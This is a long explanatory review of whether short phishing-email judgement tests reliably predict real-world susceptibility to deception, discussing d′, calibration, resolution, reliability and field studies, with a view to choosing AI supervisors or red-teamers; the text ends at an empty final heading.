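# Whether short judgement tests predict real-world susceptibility to deception and should be used to choose supervisors or red-teamers

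## What do judgement tests of deception measure?

A judgement test of deception is a short task in which a person says which items in a series are deceptive and which are honest. Psychologists have long run such tests with people telling truths and lies. More recently, several research groups have run them with emails, where the deceptive items are phishing messages, which imitate legitimate ones so that the sender can collect passwords or card numbers, or install malicious software. The researchers usually care about susceptibility, meaning how readily a person acts on deceptive messages in daily life or at work. Susceptibility is slow and awkward to observe, whereas a test takes minutes.

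Suppose an organisation is deciding whether to use a twenty-minute email test to choose supervisors or red-teamers for AI systems. Supervisors review what a system produces or does and can correct or stop it, while red-teamers try to make a system fail or misbehave to expose its weaknesses. Before asking whether high scorers do better in these jobs, the organisation has to know what the score measures, because one sitting of the test can yield at least four different scores.

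### Taking the test

Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2019), in *Better Beware*, used a fairly typical judgement test. Participants looked at a cartoon on how to spot phishing, then checked the inbox of an invented office worker, Kelly Harmon of the Soma Corporation. The inbox held 40 emails in random order: 19 phishing, 19 honest and two attention checks. One of the phishing emails is addressed to "Webmail user", links to sonna.com instead of soma.com, and threatens to deactivate the account. For each email, participants said whether it was phishing, what they would do with it, how bad it would be to fall for it, and how confident they were, on a scale from 50% to 100%. The scale starts at 50% because a guess between two answers is right half the time.

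Other versions differ in ways that affect the scores. In *An Examination of the Calibration and Resolution Skills in Phishing Email Detection*, Li, Wang and Rao (2016) gave each person 16 emails, drawn at random from a pool of 50. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024) used 40 emails and a four-point scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious", which took people about ten minutes. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018) let participants keep an email, trash it or seek more information, and counted an honest email as misjudged only if the participant trashed it. A participant who sought more information about every honest email would therefore make no errors on those emails.

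Usually about half the emails in these tests are phishing. Canfield and colleagues put the base rate (the share of items that are deceptive) at under 1% in real inboxes. They chose an even split for their own test to keep it short.

### Discrimination and response bias

The percentage of right answers, the obvious score for a judgement test, combines discrimination and response bias. Discrimination is how well a person separates deceptive items from honest ones. Response bias is a person's general tendency to call items deceptive, or honest, whatever their discrimination. For example, someone who calls every email phishing will catch all the phishing emails but show no ability to tell them from honest ones.

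Signal detection theory, a model that psychologists took over from work on radar and hearing, pulls the two apart. In this model each email gives the reader an impression of suspiciousness. Phishing emails give stronger impressions on average, but the two sets overlap, and the reader calls an email phishing when the impression passes some threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the averages of the two sets, in standard deviations. Response bias is where the reader puts the threshold. The usual formula for discrimination is

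d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of phishing emails the person catches, F is the share of honest emails the person wrongly flags, and z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A person who catches 80% of the phishing and wrongly flags 20% of the honest mail has z(H) = 0.84 and z(F) = −0.84, so d′ is about 1.68. The usual index of response bias is minus the average of the two z values, which here is zero: this person errs equally in both directions.

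A more suspicious colleague might catch 95% of the phishing and wrongly flag 48% of the honest mail. The d′ is again about 1.68, but on a test with equal numbers of each kind, the colleague gets about 73% right, compared with 80% for the first person. Which of them an employer should prefer depends on how much harm missed attacks and false alarms do, which d′ by design does not measure.

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that d′ is independent of response bias only under the assumption that both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width. Whether emails meet that assumption has to be tested, and *Signal Detection Theory (SDT) Is Effective for Modeling User Behavior Toward Phishing* (2018) examined the question for ordinary phishing and for spear-phishing, which attackers tailor to a particular victim.

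A d′ score also leaves out how sure people were. For instance, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues counted both "possibly suspicious" and "definitely suspicious" as detecting the deception.

### Calibration and resolution

Confidence ratings allow two further scores, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches the share of answers they get right. If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are correct. Resolution is how much a person's accuracy differs between their more and less confident answers. Both are components of the Brier score, which meteorologists devised for probability forecasts. Here the forecast is the person's confidence that their verdict is right.

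For each email, take the confidence as a fraction, subtract 1 if the verdict was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. To split it into parts, sort the answers into bands of similar confidence. Write N for the number of answers, n for the number in a band, f for the average confidence in the band, o for the share of right answers in the band and ō for the share right overall. Then, summing over the bands:

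- calibration = (1/N) × Σ n(f − o)², where 0 is perfect
- resolution = (1/N) × Σ n(o − ō)², where higher is better
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō), which depends only on how many answers were right
- Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

Two invented candidates, Ana and Ben, each judge ten emails and get eight right. Ana is 60% confident in five of her answers, three of which are right, and 100% confident in the other five, which are all right. Ben is 80% confident in every answer. Both are perfectly calibrated, because their accuracy at each confidence level matches their stated confidence. Uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both. Ana's accuracy at each confidence level differs from her overall accuracy by 0.2, so her resolution is 0.2² = 0.04 and her Brier score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Ben uses only one confidence level, so his resolution is 0 and his Brier score is 0.16. If a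 manager can recheck only five of each candidate's emails, rechecking Ana's 60% answers will catch both her mistakes, whereas Ben's five would have to be picked at random.

Better calibration does not always mean better resolution. Li and colleagues describe people who get the same 42% of emails right, this time with a confidence scale from 0% to 100%. One is right 40% of the time when 40% confident and 60% of the time when 60% confident. Another is right 30% and 70% of the time at those levels. The second person's ratings are less well calibrated (0.016 against 0.012) but have better resolution (0.056 against 0.044) and a better Brier score.

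Real participants resemble Ben more than Ana, but they are less well calibrated than he is. Canfield and colleagues found that 250 people averaged 85% confidence and 67% accuracy. When participants were 90–99% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. Calibration averaged 0.08, resolution 0.03 and the Brier score 0.26. Canfield and colleagues call the calibration reasonable and the resolution poor, but "reasonable" seems generous. The square root of 0.08 is about 0.28, so confidence typically differed from accuracy by roughly 28 percentage points, though part of that gap (and part of the resolution) is due to chance, because a confidence band may contain only a few emails. The Brier score is also slightly worse than the 0.25 that, as Li and colleagues note, anyone can get by guessing at random and always claiming 50% confidence.

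Resolution cannot exceed the uncertainty term, which shrinks as accuracy rises, so ranking people by resolution alone can penalise accuracy. A candidate who gets all ten emails right has a resolution of zero, because there are no wrong answers for the confidence ratings to separate from right ones, and would rank at the bottom. At the other extreme, as Fleming and Lau explain, a person who is purely guessing cannot tell lucky hits from misses. They recommend a measure called meta-d′, which is the d′ at which a person who used the confidence scale ideally would produce the observed ratings. Dividing it by the person's real d′ shows how much of the available evidence reaches the confidence rating, so a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% is lost. The two phishing studies that scored resolution, by Canfield's group and by Li's, used the plain Brier components instead.

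The meaning of "discrimination" varies by field. Li and colleagues give it as another name for resolution, while *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (2025) uses it for the gap between a person's average confidence when right and when wrong. Both meanings differ from a third, the ability to tell phishing from honest mail.

### Why resolution appeals to employers

An employer can correct for a reviewer's bad calibration. If the reviewer's "95% sure" turns out to mean 70%, the employer can read it as 70%. Zhu and Ebert, writing on how meteorologists check their forecasts, say that statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle but can never improve resolution. For example, relabelling Ben's ten identical ratings can't show which two answers were wrong.

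Resolution also affects when a person asks for help. Li and colleagues describe someone who knows less about phishing than a coworker but is more aware of the limits of that knowledge, and so phones the sender when in doubt. The coworker trusts a false impression and clicks. For a reviewer who can easily consult a specialist, resolution could matter more than a few points of accuracy.

Experiments on other tasks support the link between confidence and seeking information. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (2019), participants judged colours and could choose to see the evidence again. They did so more often in conditions where they felt less sure, even after accounting for their accuracy and speed. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025), a review, reports that this tendency is stronger in people whose confidence tracks their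 accuracy well. It also describes a study in which French participants judged whether news headlines were true and could pay a small fee to learn the answer. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, but they still wanted the answer more when they felt unsure.

The result on headlines matters most for hiring. People seem to follow their confidence whether or not it is justified, so a reviewer with poor resolution will also ask for help, but on the wrong emails. More knowledge doesn't reliably make people ask at the right times either. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026), participants given a little medical knowledge sought further information less often than those given none, by 15 percentage points, and less often than those given more, by 22. However, these experiments used colours, headlines and disease scenarios rather than emails, and none of them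 followed reviewers at work.

### Reliability, predictive validity and field measures

Even a well-defined score is useless for choosing between people if it is unreliable. Reliability is how consistently a measure ranks the same people when researchers repeat it or split it into parts. A common index is Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when a test's items tend to rank people the same way and reaches 1 when they agree completely. Canfield and colleagues found an alpha of 0.59 for accuracy across all their emails, but 0.77 for both the phishing emails and the honest emails when analyzed separately.

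They take this as a sign that people judge the two kinds of email by different processes, but response bias would produce the same pattern. A suspicious person tends to get phishing emails right and honest ones wrong, and a trusting person does the reverse. Each person's answers are then consistent within either kind of email, but the effects cancel out over the whole test. The higher figure may therefore reflect suspicion more than skill.

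Predictive validity is the correlation between test scores and a later or separate measure of real behaviour. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. If a test is unreliable, the correlation will be closer to zero, and statisticians have a correction for this. In *Replication*, Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017) distinguish predictive validity from construct validity, which is whether a test relates to other measures of what it is supposed to measure. They assessed construct validity by comparing scores on a phishing test with answers to a questionnaire about people's security intentions, and predictive validity by using logs from people's own computers.

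Those logs are a field measure, meaning a record of what people did outside the test. In the 2019 study, they came from monitoring software on participants' home computers, and the outcome was whether the computer had ever held a file that more than one virus scanner flagged as malicious. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues used simulated phishing, sending each participant 60 harmless imitation phishing emails over 30 days without their expecting them. Participants scored one point for ever opening an email, one for ever clicking a link and one for ever submitting information. Both measures are coarse, because someone who clicked once gets the same point as someone who clicked forty times, and a malicious file can reach a computer without any email.

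### Three different claims

People who say that a phishing test "works" may mean that it finds the deceptive emails, which is a claim about messages. In the 2019 study, the share of participants who recognised a phishing email ranged from 15% to 85%, depending on the email. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also cite their group's earlier work, which related how much suspicion emails aroused in the laboratory to how often emails fooled a separate group of people in the field. Such a result can help a security team decide which emails to worry about, but it cannot show that a person's score predicts that person's behaviour.

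A stronger claim is that the test can identify which people are vulnerable. To support it, researchers have to give the same people both the test and the field measure, and show that low scorers are the ones who are deceived. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues propose using their ten-minute test this way, as a diagnostic tool for clinics.

The organisation with the twenty-minute test needs the test to predict who will do a particular job well. Evidence that it does must include a record of how well people did the job, and clicks on simulated phishing emails are a doubtful substitute. Kleitman and colleagues observe that some people escape a phishing email because it does not interest them. A supervisor who has to read everything lacks that protection, and a red-teamer has to invent deceptions as well as recognise them.

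## Do people differ stably enough for a short test to rank them?

An organisation that uses an email test to choose people assumes that those at the top would still be near the top if everyone took the test again. If the order would change, much of each score is luck, which cannot predict who will later be deceived.

Error in either the test or the field measure pulls the correlation between them towards zero. Statisticians call this attenuation, and the formula for it is

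observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the field measure)

The true correlation is the one researchers would find if they could measure both things without error. Suppose it is 0.5, the test has a reliability of 0.6 and the field measure has a reliability of 0.4. Researchers would then see a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.25. Even if the true correlation were perfect, they would see only about 0.49.

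A researcher who wants to know whether skill at spotting phishing protects people can correct for error in both the test scores and the click records. An employer can correct only for error in the click records, which doesn't change how often people are really deceived. The employer still has to choose on the scores people actually got, which partly reflect luck. In the example, this lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.5 × √0.6, or about 0.39.

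### How consistent are scores on email tests?

In Canfield and colleagues' data, pooling the phishing and genuine emails lowered Cronbach's alpha from 0.77 to 0.59. Kleitman and colleagues report similar alphas for the two kinds separately, 0.80 for phishing and 0.81 for genuine emails.

Response bias can explain the drop, and Kleitman's data also show signs of it. Accuracy on phishing emails correlated at −0.29 with accuracy on genuine ones, so people who caught more phishing also tended to reject more genuine emails. Canfield's three alphas imply a correlation of about −0.36, assuming that scores on the two kinds of email have equal variance. The same calculation gives an alpha of about 0.69 for all 40 of Kleitman's emails.

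The separate scores are therefore more reliable than the combined score, but an employer who wants to select for skill rather than suspicion needs the combined score. If two people take a test with a reliability of 0.59 twice, and scores follow a normal curve, they will rank in the same order both times about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Even that is optimistic, because alpha comes from a single sitting and doesn't account for people having good and bad days. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* used data from more than 250 people who took a battery of tasks over several days. It warns that researchers may need more than one session to measure a stable trait.

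### Does an email test add anything to a reasoning test?

Kleitman's participants were 150 psychology undergraduates who took part online, in their own time, for course credit. They sorted 20 phishing and 20 genuine emails on behalf of an invented PhD student, so that their own interest in a message would not affect what they did with it. They also rated how malicious each email looked, from 0 to 100. The emails came from real inboxes, a university's IT service and public collections of phishing. Participants saw them as still images, so they could not hover over links. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, wrote a definition of phishing and took a 24-item test of verbal analogies, which was used to measure intelligence.

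Personality did not predict accuracy on either phishing or genuine emails. Scores on the analogies correlated 0.28 with accuracy on phishing emails and 0.24 with accuracy on genuine ones. The quality of a participant's definition of phishing correlated slightly more strongly with accuracy on phishing emails, at 0.32, but its correlation with accuracy on genuine emails was only 0.14 and not statistically significant.

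Kleitman and colleagues report that characteristics of the participants account for about 54% of the variance in accuracy on phishing emails and 41% on genuine ones. These figures overstate how useful the predictors are, because most of the explained variance comes from participants' ratings of how malicious the same emails were, and people can be expected to discard an email they have just rated as malicious. Without those ratings, the figures fall to about 21% and 13%.

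The correlations with intelligence look small, but they are in the same direction for both kinds of email, whereas suspicion raises accuracy on one kind and lowers it on the other. Adding the two accuracies therefore cancels much of the effect of suspicion. By a rough calculation from the published correlations, the analogies test correlates about 0.44 with the combined score, and about 0.6 after correction for error in both tests. Its correlation with the difference between the two accuracies, which reflects suspicion, is close to zero. Verbal reasoning thus seems to account for a good part of the skill in the email test and none of the suspicion.

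The overlap may not all be due to intelligence. Students who hurried through one unsupervised task probably hurried through the others. The scoring may also have helped the better reasoners, because Kleitman and colleagues counted asking for more information as correct for every email, and participants who scored higher on the analogies chose that response more often (a correlation of 0.34). The scoring can't have helped them much, though, since participants chose that response only 7–8% of the time.

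An employer who already gives applicants a reasoning test would therefore have some of the information in the email score. The rest of the score may reflect useful knowledge of phishing, or only familiarity with the kind of email that students in Sydney receive. Kleitman's study had no field measure, so to find out whether the rest predicts anything, researchers would have to give people both tests and then record how they handle real or simulated phishing.

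### Resolution is harder to measure than accuracy

A test of resolution compares a person's right answers with their wrong ones, and a short test produces few wrong ones. Someone who judges 30 of 40 emails correctly makes only ten errors to use in the comparison.

Chance also inflates the resolution scores. Even if a person's confidence has nothing to do with their accuracy, when each confidence band holds only a handful of emails, some bands will contain a higher share of right answers than others, and the Brier formula counts this as resolution. The resolution expected from chance alone is (bands − 1)/(emails − 1) × uncertainty, which is about 0.024 for someone who uses five bands and gets 67% of 38 emails right. Canfield's participants averaged 0.03. Chance could easily account for most of that, depending on how many bands each person used.

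The problem is worse with fewer emails. In *A Study on Resolution Skills in Phishing Detection* (Li, Wang and Rao, 2015), 600 people judged 16 emails each, and the same assumptions give a chance score of about 0.06. A person who uses only two bands would get a quarter of that by chance, so ranking people by resolution partly rewards them for spreading their answers over the scale. Each person got a different set of emails, so Li and colleagues adjusted for how easy each set was. An employer could avoid the need for this adjustment by giving everyone the same set.

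The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ avoids some of these faults. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, checked its reliability in a public collection of 145 datasets, in which people made simple judgements and rated their confidence. He split each person's judgements into two interleaved halves and correlated the scores from each half. With fewer than 400 judgements in each half, the correlation was 0.6 or less. It rose to about 0.7 with 400–600 and 0.85 with 600–800. He recommends at least 400 judgements.

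Email tests may need more than that. In Guggenmos's simulations, 400–600 judgements gave a reliability of about 0.8 when people were right 80% of the time, but only about 0.4 when they were right 60% of the time, because lucky guesses obscure what their confidence could reveal. Canfield's participants were right 67% of the time, which is closer to the lower figure. In the real datasets, reliability also averaged 0.83 when people gave their verdict and confidence in a single response, but 0.51 when they gave them one after the other, as email tests usually require.

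Guggenmos calls his measure test-retest reliability, but both halves came from the same dataset, so it provides little evidence about whether people keep their rank from one day to another. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, examined this using data from 70 people who made 500 judgements on each of six days. He tested how well each of 17 measures agreed across days, using a correlation that equals 1 when repeated scores agree perfectly. The table shows his results for the meta-d′ ratio and for the measure that did best, the gap between a person's average confidence when right and when wrong.

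| Judgements used | Meta-d′ ratio | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

If two people took a 100-judgement test on two different days, the meta-d′ ratio would rank them in the same order both times in about 57% of cases. The confidence gap is more stable, but it also grows when people find the task easier. Guggenmos left such measures out of his main reliability analysis because consistent scores might reflect consistent accuracy rather than consistent confidence. The Brier resolution score has the same weakness, and neither Guggenmos nor Rahnev tested it.

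Rahnev also split the data within a day and found much higher reliability, averaging 0.42 with 50 judgements and 0.86 with 100. These figures are hard to reconcile with Guggenmos's results. The increase is also larger than expected, since the standard formula for doubling a test's length predicts a rise from 0.42 to only about 0.59. The figures across days are the safer guide, and they are the ones an employer needs.

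Most of this research used quick perceptual judgements, and judging emails takes longer. Pehlivanoglu's participants judged 40 emails in about ten minutes. Someone would have to write the emails for a 400-email test, which would take about an hour and forty minutes at that pace.

A short test can, however, identify who is generally confident. In Rahnev's data, average confidence had a reliability above 0.86 however few judgements he used. *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* reports a reliability of 0.86 for 120 volunteers who played a 40-judgement game 15 times over eight weeks. People whose confidence is stable can still be consistently overconfident or underconfident.

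### Why well-established effects can rank people badly

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain why tasks with dependable average effects can fail to tell individuals apart. The usual example is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink and are slower when the word "red" appears in blue. *Reliability and statistical power* notes that researchers can show this slowing even with small samples, yet people's scores often change from one session to the next.

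Suppose the clashing word slows everyone by 25 to 35 milliseconds, and one session measures each person's delay with a typical error of 15 milliseconds. The average delay across 50 people will be clearly above zero, but their ranking will mostly reflect measurement error. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* reports Hedge and colleagues' suggestion that researchers may even have favoured tasks on which people differ little, because a small spread makes an average effect easier to detect.

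On average, Canfield's participants were 18 percentage points more confident in their judgements about phishing than they were accurate. If most people share that overconfidence, it is a good reason to warn everyone, but measuring it would be a poor way to choose between them.

Many of the unreliable tasks score people by the difference between two closely related results, such as reaction times with and without a clashing word. Subtraction removes most of the variation between people that the two results share but keeps the error in both. d′ has the same problem to some extent, because it subtracts false alarms from hits and suspicious people have more of both.

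Better design can make short tests more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that modified decision-conflict tasks gave reliable individual scores in fewer than 100 trials. Designers of email tests could try something similar by picking emails on which good and bad judges disagree, and dropping those that fool nearly everyone or no one. But those experiments measured how people handle conflicting information, so the improvement may not carry over to confidence ratings on emails.

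### Are the same people deceived again and again?

The formula also includes the reliability of the field measure. If who clicks on a phishing email depends mostly on chance, even a perfect test will predict clicks badly.

Security teams often call employees who repeatedly fall for simulated phishing emails "repeat clickers". In *The enduring mystery of the repeat Clickers*, Canham, Fiore and colleagues (2019) argue that these employees are a persistent minority. They suggest that the behaviour may come from traits such as personality, or from traits combined with a person's culture or situation. This matters for hiring because, if culture or situation plays a part, someone who clicks repeatedly in one job might stop in another.

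A few people can do much of the clicking without being a distinct group. Fortra's *How to successfully manage repeat clickers*, a guide from a security company, cites an analysis in which about 6% of 6,000 employees accounted for nearly 29% of the failures. If all 6,000 were identical, and each received five emails with a 10% chance of failing each time, the 6% who failed most often would account for about 26% of the failures by chance alone. Chance would explain less if each person received more emails, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many they received.

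Following the same people from one email to the next is more informative. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 17 simulated campaigns at a university. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not, and the researchers attributed most of this gap to stable differences between people. So people do differ, but the two percentages imply a correlation of only about 0.12 between clicking on one email and clicking on the next.

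A field measure can make up for this by using more emails. If any two emails correlate at 0.12, the standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.35 for a record of four emails and 0.58 for ten. Reaching 0.8 takes about thirty emails. These figures are rough because emails differ in difficulty, and clicking on one may change how a person treats the next.

*Not All Victims Are Created Equal* (Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs, 2024), a study published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), surveyed people at a university and then sent each of them four phishing emails and four harmless control emails over four weeks. Repeat clickers, identified from their responses to the four phishing emails, spent less time working online than the comparison groups but checked their email more often. They also believed more strongly that they controlled what happened to them, and enjoyed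 effortful thinking less.

With so few emails, some of these repeat clickers were probably unlucky. The study also took place shortly after the COVID-19 shutdown of in-person classes, which Canham and colleagues say probably affected the results. If the difference in checking email is real, it is a stable habit that a judgement test would miss, because the test makes everyone read every message. The study showed more clearly that emails' scores on the NIST Phish Scale, which rates how hard a phishing email is to detect, closely matched the share of people who clicked.

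These reliabilities limit the correlation that any study of test scores and clicks can find. If an email test has a reliability of 0.6 and its true correlation with susceptibility is again 0.5, researchers who record each person's responses to ten simulated emails should expect a correlation of about 0.30. With four emails, they should expect about 0.23 and would need roughly 145 participants for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero.

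## Do people who score well on phishing tests click less in daily life?

Two studies have compared results on the Phishing Email Suspicion Test, a laboratory task, with what people did with phishing emails in their own inboxes. Both found a correlation of about −0.2, but the earlier study compared emails, and only the later one compared people.

### Suspicious-looking emails drew fewer clicks

Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020), in *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, asked 97 University of Arizona students to rate how suspicious 160 emails were on a four-point scale. Half the emails were phishing, and half of those came from a pool of 84 that the group had already used in a field experiment. In that experiment, 158 other people each received 21 of the 84 emails over 21 days without expecting them, while a browser plugin recorded their clicks. Each of the 84 emails therefore had an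 average suspicion rating from the students and a click rate from about 40 recipients.

Emails that looked more suspicious to the students had drawn fewer clicks, with a rank correlation of −0.22 (p = 0.048). One figure caption in the paper reverses this direction. With only 84 emails, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to just below zero. The true relation could be stronger than −0.22, because 40 of the emails drew no clicks at all, so their click rates are identical even if some were more convincing than others. Hakim and colleagues call the effect relatively small and say it needs replication.

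Even a much stronger correlation would not show that the test identifies vulnerable people, because the students who took it were not the people who received the emails in their inboxes. Suppose all 97 students were equally good judges. They would still find a clumsy delivery notice less convincing than a polished security alert, and people in the field would still click on the notice less often, so the correlation across emails would still appear. Hakim and colleagues say that their result does not cover the susceptibility of individuals, and that testing this would require giving the same people both tasks.

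They also suggest which scores such a study might use. They modelled each student's ratings as

rating = bias + a × (suspiciousness of this email) + b × (suspiciousness of the last email) + c × (last rating)

where an email's suspiciousness is its average rating from all the students. The first term is the student's response bias, and a, the slope, is how closely the student follows the group. The other two terms allow for the order of the emails: an email looked slightly safer after a suspicious one, and each rating drifted towards the one before.

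The slope rewards agreement with other students rather than accuracy, which is a drawback in a measure of skill. The most convincing phishing email had an average rating of only 1.46 out of 4, so a student who correctly called it "definitely suspicious" would have lowered their own slope.

### The same people, tested both ways

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, ran the missing study, comparing test scores with responses to simulated phishing in daily life. Their 182 participants, aged 18 to 90 and from north-central Florida, had signed up for research on how well people "understand themselves and others", for up to $430. Over a month, the researchers sent the 60 simulated phishing emails to participants' personal accounts. Each email used the participant's first name and linked to a page that asked for details such as a phone number. Participants later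 took the 40-email short form of the suspicion test.

People with a higher d′ on the test had lower susceptibility scores in the field, with a correlation of −0.21 (p = 0.006). By the standard formulas, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.35 to −0.07, and the two scores share about 4% of their variance. So the scores are probably linked in this group, but the link could be anywhere from negligible to modest.

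Pehlivanoglu and colleagues write in their abstract that test performance "predicted" susceptibility, but participants took the test after the month of emails. Some may have noticed the odd messages and become better at spotting them before the test. Others may have clicked and become warier in general. The correlation could be higher or lower if people took the test first, as job applicants would. The researchers call for studies that follow people forward in time.

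### What the field score leaves out

The field score runs from 0 to 3, with one point each for ever opening, clicking and submitting. People normally have to take these steps in that order, so the score is in effect the furthest step they reached with any of the 60 emails. With that many emails, even careful people are likely to slip at least once. The table shows how likely a person is to click at least once if their chance of clicking is the same for each email.

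| Chance of clicking on each email | Chance of clicking at least once in 60 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 70% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 20% | almost 100% |

The score can separate careful people from extremely careful ones, but it gives the same result for someone who clicks on one email in twenty and someone who clicks on one in five, unless one of them also submits information. Counting clicks would have kept that difference. If clicks on any two emails correlate at 0.12, as in the university records that Hydari and colleagues analysed, a count over 60 emails would have a reliability of about 0.89. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues have posted their data, so other researchers may be able to check whether a count gives a stronger correlation.

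Opening an email is also weak evidence that it deceived anyone, since people often open a message to find out whether it is genuine. Tracking software usually detects an opening when the mail program loads a hidden image, which some programs do automatically and others block. The researchers changed their servers and sender addresses during the project to get past spam filters, but a participant with a strict filter could still have scored zero without ever seeing the emails.

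The bias term in Hakim and colleagues' model, or the share of phishing emails a person catches, might predict clicks better than d′ does. The simulated emails were all phishing, and participants lost nothing by ignoring genuine mail, so a person who distrusted everything would have got a perfect field score. d′ is designed to exclude this general distrust. However, choosing people by either of the other measures would select for suspicion rather than skill.

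### How much of the link comes from age?

Older participants did worse on both tasks. In Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' regressions, d′ fell by 0.008 per year of age, or 0.4 over fifty years. The odds of a higher field score rose by about 2.7% per year, or nearly fourfold over fifty years. If age affects both scores, they will correlate even if judgement makes no difference among people of the same age. For example, older people might click more only because they read more of their personal email.

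The usual way to hold age constant is the partial correlation:

partial correlation = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the correlation between the test and the field score, a is the correlation between age and the test, and b is the correlation between age and the field score. If age correlated equally strongly with both the test and the field score, in opposite directions, each correlation would have to be about 0.46 to explain the whole −0.21. The published regressions suggest something nearer 0.3, which would make the partial correlation about −0.13, with a 95% interval from about −0.27 to just above zero. This estimate is rough because the regressions also adjusted for education, income and several other variables. The posted data would give a better one. Some of the link probably remains among people of the same age, but 182 participants are too few to be confident of that.

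The effect of age also depends on which test people take. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite one experiment in which older people detected more phishing emails than younger ones, and another in which young adults were more likely to give information to phishing websites. If older people do better on a test but worse in the field, age will weaken the correlation rather than strengthen it. The correlation of −0.21 may therefore not hold for a different email test, even a similar one.

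It may not carry over to a workforce either. Only 42% of the participants had a job, and few employers have staff aged from 18 to 90. With a narrower range of ages, age would contribute less to the correlation. (Where it does contribute, an employer selecting on the test would partly be selecting on age.)

Older people who had weak working memory and carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, also did particularly poorly on both tasks. That finding is uncertain, because the researchers examined several cognitive abilities and the p-values for this one were 0.036 and 0.042. If it is real, part of the correlation comes from a group that is rare among job applicants.

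### Is the test "ecologically valid"?

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues describe their short test as "ecologically valid", meaning that it reflects behaviour outside the laboratory. The correlation of −0.21 is reasonable support for this if it requires only some relation between test scores and that behaviour. *Older age shown as major risk factor in falling for phishing scams*, a University of Florida news item from the McKnight Brain Institute, calls the test a "strong indicator of who is most susceptible". That description is too strong, because the scores leave about 96% of the variance unexplained.

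Measurement error may be hiding a stronger relation. If the test has a reliability of 0.6 and the field score 0.5, a correlation of −0.21 implies a true correlation of about −0.38, which is a good reason to build a longer test and a better field measure. For an employer using the ten-minute version, the relevant figure is about −0.30, which corrects only for error in the field score and makes no allowance for age.

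### Studies that only predict another test

Much of the research on "susceptibility" never observes anyone receiving a phishing email. In *Real or bogus*, Chen, YeckehZaare and Zhang (2018) tried to predict susceptibility among business and finance staff at a large American university. They gave 1,201 staff a quiz that showed seven websites or emails and asked whether each was genuine. Of these staff, 811 then played three games for money. One measured willingness to take risks through choices between lotteries, and another measured trust by having players send money to a partner who might not return it. The other measured curiosity by how much players offered to pay to learn which lottery had determined their winnings, when the information was no longer of any use to them.

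Staff who disliked risk, trusted less or were more curious made more mistakes on the quiz. But the quiz is itself a judgement test, so the study shows only that one set of laboratory tasks predicts another. The mistakes also mostly reflected too much suspicion, which would make people less likely to click. Risk-averse and curious staff tended to take genuine items for phishing, and less trusting staff were more often unsure about genuine ones. Because five of the seven items were phishing, anyone who called everything phishing would have scored 5, slightly above the average of 4.97.

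Chen and colleagues report that phishing had compromised about 1,500 of the university's email accounts in recent years. They had already matched quiz scores to personnel records. With suitable privacy safeguards, they could also have matched the scores to the compromised accounts to test whether low scorers were more likely to have had their accounts compromised.

Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, gave 224 students and staff a 36-email task "as a proxy for fraud susceptibility". Some participants also answered three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and those who avoided these answers tended to have a higher d′ (a correlation of 0.26). This suggests that reflective people do better on email tests, which fits the link with verbal reasoning that Kleitman and colleagues found. The study doesn't show whether reflective people click less when they aren't taking a test.

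Asking people whether they would click on a phishing email is no substitute for observing whether they do. *Predicting User Susceptibility to Phishing Based on Multidimensional Features* counts 609 of 1,105 volunteers (55%) as "successfully attacked" based on their answers to a questionnaire about whether they would click. Sommestad and Karlzén, in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, report an average susceptibility rate of 21% across 48 papers on field experiments. The emails were different, so the gap doesn't prove that questionnaires exaggerate susceptibility, but it is a reason not to treat the two kinds of figure as interchangeable.

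In a field experiment on phishing described in an article from TED, participants read 21 new phishing emails and said they were unlikely to click on them, yet 43% had clicked at least once during the study. These results can be reconciled, because if participants had received 21 emails during the study and had a 2.6% chance of clicking on each, about 43% would have clicked at least once. It would be more informative to know whether the people who thought themselves most likely to click were the ones who had. The closest evidence in the article is that adults over 62 were more susceptible than those under 37 but less aware of it.

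Recent work still infers behaviour from ratings. In *Spot the Scam* (2026), younger and older adults became more cautious about emails after an intervention but no better at telling scams from honest messages. The paper suggests that this caution may make them less vulnerable. That is plausible, since people who distrust more emails should click on fewer, but ratings alone cannot confirm it.

### The missing study of employees

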